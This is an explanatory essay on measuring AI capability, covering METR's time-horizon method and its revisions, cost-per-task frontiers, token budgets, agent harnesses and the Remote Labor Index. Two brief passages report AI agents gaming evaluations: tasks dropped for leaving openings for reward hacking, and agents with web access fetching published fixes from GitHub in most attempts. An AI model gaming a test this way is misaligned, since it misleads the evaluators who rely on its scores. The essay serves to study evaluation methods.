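Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the task's human time. Each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds of success by *B*. This is the same logistic curve that the ECI uses, with log₂ *t* in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The ECI has to infer difficulty from AI systems' scores, whereas METR takes it from people's times, so METR's scale has a real unit, time.

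Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine similar tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated ones.

### Reading off the horizon

At a 50% chance of success, the log-odds are 0, so log₂ *t* = *A*/*B*. Suppose the fit gives *A* = 4.993 and *B* = 0.6, with *t* in minutes. Then log₂ *t* is 8.32 and the 50% horizon is 320 minutes, or 5 hours and 20 minutes.

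For the 80% horizon, the log-odds have to be ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. To raise them from 0 to 1.386, log₂ *t* has to fall by 1.386/0.6 = 2.31, which makes the task shorter by a factor of 2^2.31, or about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 65 minutes. Other points on the same curve show how gradual the decline is:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% |
| 65 minutes | 80% |
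| 5 hours 20 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 28% |
| 40 hours | 15% |

This system would fail one in twenty tasks that take people ten minutes, but complete more than a quarter of those that take 16 hours.

A buyer might prefer to know the 99% horizon, which on this curve is about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish it. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

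Even the 80% horizon is less informative than it looks. The curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones, as Thomas Kwa explained in a January note for METR (2026). Suppose the system in the example improves only on very long tasks. The fitted curve becomes flatter, and *B* might fall to 0.5 while the 50% horizon rises to 400 minutes. The 80% horizon would then be 400/2^(1.386/0.5), or about 59 minutes, down from 65, even though the system had not become worse at anything.

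### The horizon is not how long the AI works

The two hours in a two-hour horizon measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, though people often take them to mean that an AI system can work alone for two hours. A system that spends all night on a task that takes a person an hour has completed a one-hour task. When AI systems complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things.

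A task can involve a lot of work without being long. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem, and nobody can understand the later problems without working through the earlier ones.

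A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the system always completes half of them and never the other half, or that it has an even chance on each. METR's results for GPT-5 lie in between. Its horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying and keeping the best attempt therefore helps less than it would if the system had an even chance on each task. In that case, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, but GPT-5 could not have got much beyond two thirds because it always failed on about a third of the tasks.

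Across METR's data, too, a system's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, as assumed in METR's curve, the figure would be about 60%.

### Version 1.1 and the doubling time

METR published a second version of its estimates in January 2026, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Many of the revised or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or openings for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

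The additional long tasks narrowed the uncertainty in the horizon estimates. METR calculates this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and runs, refitting the curve each time and seeing how much the horizon varies. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes under the first version, with an interval from 110 to 1,268, and 320 minutes under version 1.1, with an interval from 170 to 729. The newer interval is still wide, running from under three hours to over twelve.

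METR measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the other 26. Of all 228 tasks, 29% rely on estimates, which works out to about a fifth of the shorter tasks and more than four fifths of the long ones. The horizons of the strongest systems depend most on the long tasks.

The two versions also give different doubling times:

| Models included in the trend | First version | Version 1.1 |
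|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row can't differ much between columns, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their old values in both. In the middle row, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by 4.6 in a year, while 131 days multiplies it by 6.9.

The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimate for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose from 289 to 320. Over the 32 months between these two models, the horizon grew 54-fold (5.7 doublings) under the first version and 91-fold (6.5 doublings) under version 1.1. METR changed its harness at the same time, but this accounts for only a small share of the difference.

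METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. Raji and colleagues criticized general benchmarks for the same reason, saying their tasks seemed to be whatever was available. The confidence interval for the old doubling time, 129 to 211 days, includes the new value of 131. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share 155 tasks. A shift this large from changing only some of the tasks suggests that the doubling time depends on METR's particular collection more than the interval implies.

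Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. In March METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Alexander Barry reported in a note for METR (2026) that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction.

Summarizing the data with one doubling time assumes that growth is exponential. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the data on AI models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to the later version 1.1 data, and all four did about equally well. They give similar estimates for the past but very different ones for later dates. Moss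 also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

### How far to trust the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though it may come from two or three successful attempts or from an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain.

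Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, so including them widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more, and one could arise if METR's contractors were all faster or slower than the professionals a reader has in mind. If they differed from those professionals in speed by as much as individuals typically differ from one another on the same task, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 320 minutes could instead be 139 or 736 minutes.

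Leaving out failed attempts introduces another error. Suppose four people try a task, and two finish in two hours while the other two give up after six. METR would record the task as taking two hours, though a typical professional would evidently need longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

METR itself expects its times to be wrong in the other direction. Its contractors see each task for the first time, so they take longer than an employee who has worked on the same software for years. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. The two corrections don't simply offset each other, because the first is for a newcomer's time if nobody gave up, and the second is for an experienced colleague's time. A company that wants to know what it would save by using an AI system usually needs the experienced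 colleague's time, which would give shorter horizons than METR's.

Most of these errors don't change the doubling time. If every human time is too low by a factor of two, every horizon is too low by the same factor, and the doubling time stays the same. It changes only if that factor varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. Their times would then understate how long an ordinary professional needs, but only on the long tasks. If the longest tasks took twice as long as recorded and the short ones were right, the horizon would have grown from 3.5 to 640 minutes instead of 320, which is one more doubling in the same period. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

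### Whether every doubling is the same step

METR's plot has a logarithmic scale, so the distance from 3 minutes to 30 is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These distances represent equal amounts of progress only if a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people, as METR's formula assumes.

Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption with the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models completed it, and allowed the relationship between difficulty and human time to be nonlinear. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI system than a typical 2-minute one. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than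 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

They don't offer a cause. Some 30-minute tasks may take people longer mainly because they involve more reading and typing, which add little difficulty for an AI system.

They tested the bent curve by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. It did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the correction changes the trend's earlier values more than its latest ones.

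Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also suggests that METR's plot may measure ability better than it measures time. They estimated each model's ability directly, as the ECI does, then stretched and shifted the results to fit METR's scale. These rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. The straight-line formula uses a model's results on all tasks, so it captures overall ability well even though it gives the wrong number of minutes for horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. This error has little effect on forecasts that follow the trend, but it makes a reading such as "15 minutes" less reliable for planning work.

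The line may not stay straight beyond METR's longest tasks in these data, which take people about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off somewhere past that length, horizons could rise quickly with little gain in ability. If difficulty instead rises steeply, horizons could stall while systems keep improving.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software and related fields and are cleaner than most work, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't show that an AI system can do a day's work in any office job. Employees have to deal with colleagues and clients, and often no script could check their work. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make work messy and found that AI systems did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that success also drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In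 a comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons based on work inside AI companies were also much shorter, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

METR has also used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in several other fields. Most of these horizons also grew exponentially, but from different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Even a spread of two orders of magnitude would mean that a system with a five-hour horizon in one field had a three-minute horizon in another.

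The similar trends in other fields are weaker support than they seem. A critic on the news site Transformer objects that many of the human times in those fields are annotators' guesses, and that AI companies are training their models aggressively for all of the benchmarks involved. If so, the trends share errors and do not confirm each other independently. The source of the times matters even within software. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled faster on SWE-bench Verified than on their own tasks, and they attributed the difference to that benchmark's time annotations.

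In some fields a time horizon hardly makes sense. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that, on video-understanding tasks, how long people took had little to do with whether AI systems succeeded. A person has to watch a long film to answer a question about it, even if the question is easy. Using thousands of evaluations by workers, Mertens and colleagues found in 2026 that human time also predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

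Time horizons can be misleading when human time barely affects the success rate, because *B* in the formula is then small, say 0.1 instead of 0.6. With *B* at 0.1, a system with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about one second. A gain of only five percentage points on 320-minute tasks, from 50% to 55%, would quadruple its 50% horizon to more than 21 hours. For work of this kind, a plain success rate on a well-chosen set of tasks is more informative.

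### The November 2026 update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described version 1.1's enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. METR estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the strongest systems were failing very few. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the plot in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

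METR published new results on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development, and report that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. They use both time horizons and METR's own capability index, the MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones.

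*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. The doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the two that METR found in January, which were 131 days for models from 2023 onward and 89 days for models from 2024 onward.

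A rough check gives a similar pace. The measured task length rose from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is a factor of 7.5, or 2.9 doublings in ten months, so each doubling took about 3.4 months. The two values come from different sets of tasks, and given what happened in January, the close match may be partly luck. Still, the match makes it unlikely that the new tasks alone produced the fast trend.

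METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models had to rate philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. AI companies can train models by trial and error on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. It is harder to train them this way on tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to see that a choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been skeptical of claims about fast AI progress, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

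The press accounts of the evaluation-design task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, after being "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Perhaps METR set the bar below what its staff would call useful. Either way, models seem to have improved at this task within a year, but nobody can yet say how fast, because the change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit. The verdict also depends on what METR's researchers look for in an evaluation. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

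## How effort, tools and cost change a score

METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete, but not what the attempt costs. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap in most measures of AI progress. Researchers plotted scores against time but left out the resources used to achieve them: data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, hardware, computation, network facilities and development time.

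Some of these costs arise once and others with every new user. Early speech recognition programs needed hours of adjustment for each person. If a program costs $10 million to build and $50 to adapt to each user, the average cost is $10,050 with 1,000 users and $51 with 10 million. A program that needs no adjustment can therefore be an advance even if it makes as many mistakes as the old one. Automation can also burden people who had no say in adopting it. When companies replaced telephone staff with automated menus, they saved on wages, but their customers lost time and got frustrated.

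### The Pareto frontier

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension, including costs, and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates. Switching from one system on the frontier to another means accepting a worse result on at least one dimension.

A user can also reduce all the dimensions to a single number, called utility, if their preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the user can compare any two combinations of performance and cost, and transitive if a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In the simplest case, utility is the value of the performance minus the sum of the costs. Two users can agree on every measurement and still rank systems differently, because they value performance, money and time differently. A method that is modestly faster but needs far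 more computing power may be worth a lot to a large technology company and almost nothing to a lone researcher.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried the idea on two families of systems. The first was DeepMind's series of game programs, which began with AlphaGo. They compared the programs on playing strength, computation and reliance on human play, which they measured by the strength of the players a program had learned from. The frontier consisted of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero dominated the earlier AlphaGo Fan because it played better with less computation and no human games. Many people considered AlphaZero a breakthrough, but it was not on the frontier. Its main advance was that it could also learn chess and shogi, and the three dimensions did not include generality.

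AlphaZero's case shows how much the frontier depends on the choice of dimensions. Adding a dimension can bring new systems onto the frontier, but it can remove a system only if that system was tied with another on every existing dimension. With enough dimensions, nearly every system is on the frontier, so it no longer helps anyone choose between them.

The second family consisted of programs that play Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment. Most of the data came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation's 2017 notebook. The frontier included both the high-scoring Reactor programs and a simple linear method that scored much lower but needed little computation. Early researchers pursued higher scores with little regard for computation, and later ones paid more attention to efficiency. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had to estimate the computation for many of the programs, and none of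 the papers in either family adequately reported the hardware.

### Cost per task in October 2026

Cost figures are easier to find now. For version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis published the average cost of running each model on one of the index's tasks:

| System, at maximum effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
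| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Invented system | 50 | $5.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol dominates the invented system, scoring five points higher at about a quarter of the cost. Claude Opus 5.5 likewise dominated a real model, Claude Fable 5.1, scoring higher for $3 less per task. Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task, the most among the ten highest-scoring models.

Among the three real systems in the table, those with higher scores also cost more per task. A user who can spend $2 per task has to use GPT-6.1 Sol, one who can spend $7 can use GPT-6 Astra, and one with no limit might use Claude Opus 5.5. Users who can afford all three may still choose differently, depending on how much they value a higher score. Moving from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6 Astra costs $2.49 per additional point, and moving from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Opus 5.5 costs $3.80 for one more point. Someone who values a point at $3 per task would therefore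 choose GPT-6 Astra. These costs per point are rough because the published scores are rounded.

A user can also combine systems. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that sending each task to one of two agents at random can achieve any trade-off between cost and score on the straight line between them. Sending half of the tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and half to GPT-6.1 Sol would yield about 56.5 points for $5.66. At GPT-6 Astra's cost, a mixture of the two would score about 56.7, so GPT-6 Astra adds little as a third option. Mixing works here because users pay by the task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that it doesn't work for costs such as training, since someone who trains two systems pays for both in full.

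The frontier can move even when no system changes. In September, on an older version of the index, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put their costs at $1.99 and $3.26 per task, so Gemini 4 Argon dominated. But its price included a temporary 50% discount, and at the standard price of $3.98 per task, GPT-6 Astra would dominate. Gemini 4 Argon also used 62,000 output tokens per task to GPT-6 Astra's 27,000, so GPT-6 Astra would dominate on a chart that plotted score against tokens instead of dollars, regardless of the discount.

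Neither costs nor scores are comparable across versions of an index. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task rose from $3.26 in September to $6.24 in October, after Artificial Analysis changed several of the tests.

### Effort and token budgets

The figures in the table are for maximum effort. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 instead of 58 and costs $0.98 per task, about a tenth as much. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one. Opus 5.5 at low effort is poor value, though, because GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scores 20 points higher for 29 cents more per task.

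Models differ in how much they gain from higher effort. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports results on 161 general tasks and counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 percentage points between low and high effort, nearly all of it between medium and high. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8% at low effort, 61.5% at medium and 60.2% at high, and its users paid for more than twice as many output tokens for little or no gain in score.

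Rankings can therefore depend on the token limit. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models on three reasoning benchmarks, with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. The order of the models changed with the limit on all three benchmarks. On 3 to 19% of the questions, a model did worse with more tokens, even after the researchers accounted for answers that the limit had cut short. The largest limit is tiny compared with the millions of tokens that agents can use on a task.

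McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues studied budgets of that size at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in one harness on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and the researchers recorded how many tokens it had used when it first reached its best result. The table compares the budgets that evaluators typically allow with the study's larger ones. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

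| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

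McFadyen and colleagues say TerminalBench scores have little room to improve beyond typical token budgets, but they raised the budget by only 37%. Scores rose almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as they did on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, is the clear case of a benchmark on which more tokens do not help.

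Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets, solving harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, solving them more reliably. A fixed budget can thus hide part of the difference between generations. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows the effect on time horizons for short hacking tasks. The best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. METR also limits tokens in its tests, so its doubling times may depend on the limit too.

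A system that runs out of tokens would not necessarily succeed with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an anonymous "Model E" that regularly reached its token limit on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. A much larger limit barely raised its success rate, and the model may have used the tokens unproductively.

### Repeated attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts a model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it got only a neutral acknowledgment. Scoring the best answer in each attempt instead of the first raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points with feedback and 9 without.

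Whether a score should include these gains depends on the use. Feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, or a programmer, who can run tests. But nobody can tell a doctor or a historian which of twelve answers to a new question is right. Even the 9-point gain without feedback is generous, because it counts a task as solved if any answer was correct, though the model might not have known which one to submit. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they had found it.

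### Harnesses and tools

METR tested the effect of its harness when it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It ran five models in both on its original tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was higher in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria, but that difference could be chance. On the enlarged set of tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

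The effects were much larger in other comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests the analysis of biological data, the same model scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a specialized harness called Latch.

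Such gaps are hard to interpret without knowing how much a score varies when the same setup is run again. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this by running seven models in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and repeating many of the runs. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Switching the model changed 26%. No harness was best for every model.

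The choice of harness did matter for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks. It probably lost some of those points because it does not prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A result from one model is therefore a poor guide to which harness suits another.

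Liu and Han's findings do not rule out the large gaps elsewhere. Their harnesses all gave the models what they needed to edit code, whereas a specialized biology harness may add something that a general one lacks. How well a harness fits the benchmark also affects the score. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% when minimally connected to a coding benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected.

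Tools can change what a test measures as well as the score. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the internet. Removing ordinary tools made much less difference. Claude Opus 5 solved almost the same number of hard tasks in Claude Code without its file-editing tools, and again without its command line.

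A harness can also change the cost of a result. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. The most expensive harness cost only 8% more per task than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, with no detectable gain in solved tasks for the latter.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a far larger gap. The OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness, although their success rates differed by at most 8 points on 50 tasks. Much of this gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens. An agent normally resends the whole conversation at every step, yet Goose's totals work out to fewer than 800 tokens per turn, less than mini-SWE-agent's instructions alone. Goose probably left some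 tokens out of its count. OpenCode and a third harness, OpenHands, reported tokens in the same way, and their counts differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

### How firm the frontier is

Text that is sent again also makes it hard to calculate costs in dollars, because providers charge much less for input they have recently processed. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated costs from the public records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. One run had a published cost of $489.29 but came to $41.76 with the discount included.

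The scores along a frontier are uncertain too. Srinivasan and Menzies compared frontier systems with the next more expensive one on the frontier, making 35 comparisons across seven benchmarks. In 27 of the comparisons, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. On SWE-bench, the best run cost $170.78 and a cheaper one $34.16. The best run solved 7 more of the 48 tasks, but this could be chance. For example, if the best run solved ten tasks that the cheaper run failed, and the cheaper run solved three that the best run failed, two equally good systems would split those 13 tasks at least that unevenly about 9% of the time.

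Even so, the best estimate is that the more expensive system solves 7 more tasks for an additional $137, or about $20 each, so it would be a mistake to treat the two systems as equal. A company that would pay an engineer $200 to fix one of those bugs has good reason to take a chance on the more expensive system, or to pay for more test tasks first.

### Fixed budgets in government evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compares models under fixed token budgets. Its 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro ran every model in the same simple agent harness, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on two other benchmarks. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models. It also warned that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably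 in part because of the budget and the harness. Since newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, the gap might have been wider with more tokens.

CAISI also compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Token prices alone would not have settled which model was cheaper to use, because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input but less for output and a fifth as much for repeated input. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that a US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at the time, at a similar level of performance.

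The 2026 comparison counts only tasks that both models solved, so it compares them on the same tasks but leaves out the cost of failures. Suppose two models each solve half of their tasks at $1 per success, but each failure costs $1 with the first model and $5 with the second. Under CAISI's method, they would appear equally expensive, but a customer would pay $2 per solved task for the first and $6 for the second.

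UK AISI and CAISI allow many more tokens when they test dangerous abilities. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models completed it in six and seven. AISI found that no model it tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so they would presumably all have scored zero under CAISI's 1-million-token budget.

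### What to report

Evaluators could report the best score they can achieve, the score at a fixed budget, or the whole curve of score against cost.

The best achievable score is closest to what a safety evaluator needs, because a determined attacker may spend heavily. But a test gives only a lower bound on that score, and the bound depends on how hard the evaluator tried. A developer that spends months tuning a harness for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's will report a misleading gap between the two. Picking the best of several runs can also raise a score through luck, which is a problem for the tables in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) because they list each agent's best run.

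A fixed budget makes comparisons cheaper and easier to repeat. It suits a buyer whose own budget is similar, but a different budget might reverse the ranking. Setting the budget in tokens favors models with expensive tokens, while setting it in dollars makes the result depend on prices at the time of the test. A budget that was ample for older models can also stop newer ones before they finish, so keeping it constant for years may understate progress.

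The curve includes the information the other two rules provide, up to the largest budget tested. Producing it can require little more than a single test at that budget, because evaluators can record when each task was first solved and read off the results for smaller budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues did. This does not work for effort settings, which change how a model behaves from the start and so need separate runs. A curve also applies to only one harness and one rule about feedback, and when two curves cross, neither system scores higher at every budget.

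On balance, the curve of score against budget is the best default for agents. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recommended in 2018 that researchers report the whole region of performance and cost that a method covers. For headlines and tables, evaluators can report a single point near the intended users' budget, if they also name the harness and give the spread between repeated runs. For dangerous abilities, they should keep raising the budget until doing so no longer lets the agent solve harder tasks. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" in this way.

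A company choosing a coding agent may not be able to afford curves for dozens of candidates. Srinivasan and Menzies tested a simpler method, successive halving, on past results. It spends the same small amount testing each candidate, drops the lower-scoring half and repeats the process with the rest. On SWE-bench, it usually found an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one, for 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent on every task. That figure depends on the company knowing in advance what each task will cost, and the method's advantage over alternatives shrinks when the company doesn't know.

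## Tests and trials on real work

A buyer who finds the best-scoring agent for a given budget still doesn't know whether its work is good enough to use. Some studies test criterion validity directly by having people judge AI systems' work on professional tasks. Others follow one system closely through a long task in a real setting, or measure how fast people work with and without AI.

### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

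The Remote Labor Index measures how much freelance work AI agents can do to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The two organizations recruited 358 freelancers from the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checks, and with some projects from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video production and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the product that a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

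An agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide, by majority, whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

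In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 out of 240 projects. Those 6 were worth less than the average project, and together made up only 1.2% of the total value. Across all the agents, 46% of the products were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete, such as videos that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple web graphics.

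The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the products would agree on 95% of them, because they would both reject nearly everything. At an automation rate of 41%, random agreement would be only about 52%, so high agreement would be much stronger evidence of reliability. However, Mazeika and colleagues audited every product that the evaluators had accepted, which guards against false successes.

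The professionals score 100% by definition, because the collection includes only projects that somebody completed successfully. A second freelancer with the same brief would presumably fail some of the time, so an agent could match a typical freelancer while completing fewer than 100% of the projects. But the projects leave out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team, so an agent that completed all 240 could still be a poor replacement for people who do such work.

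### From 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months

The best published rate rose to 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and to 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column of this table shows how often an agent would have to satisfy each requirement to reach these rates, if every project had ten independent requirements and failing any one meant rejection.

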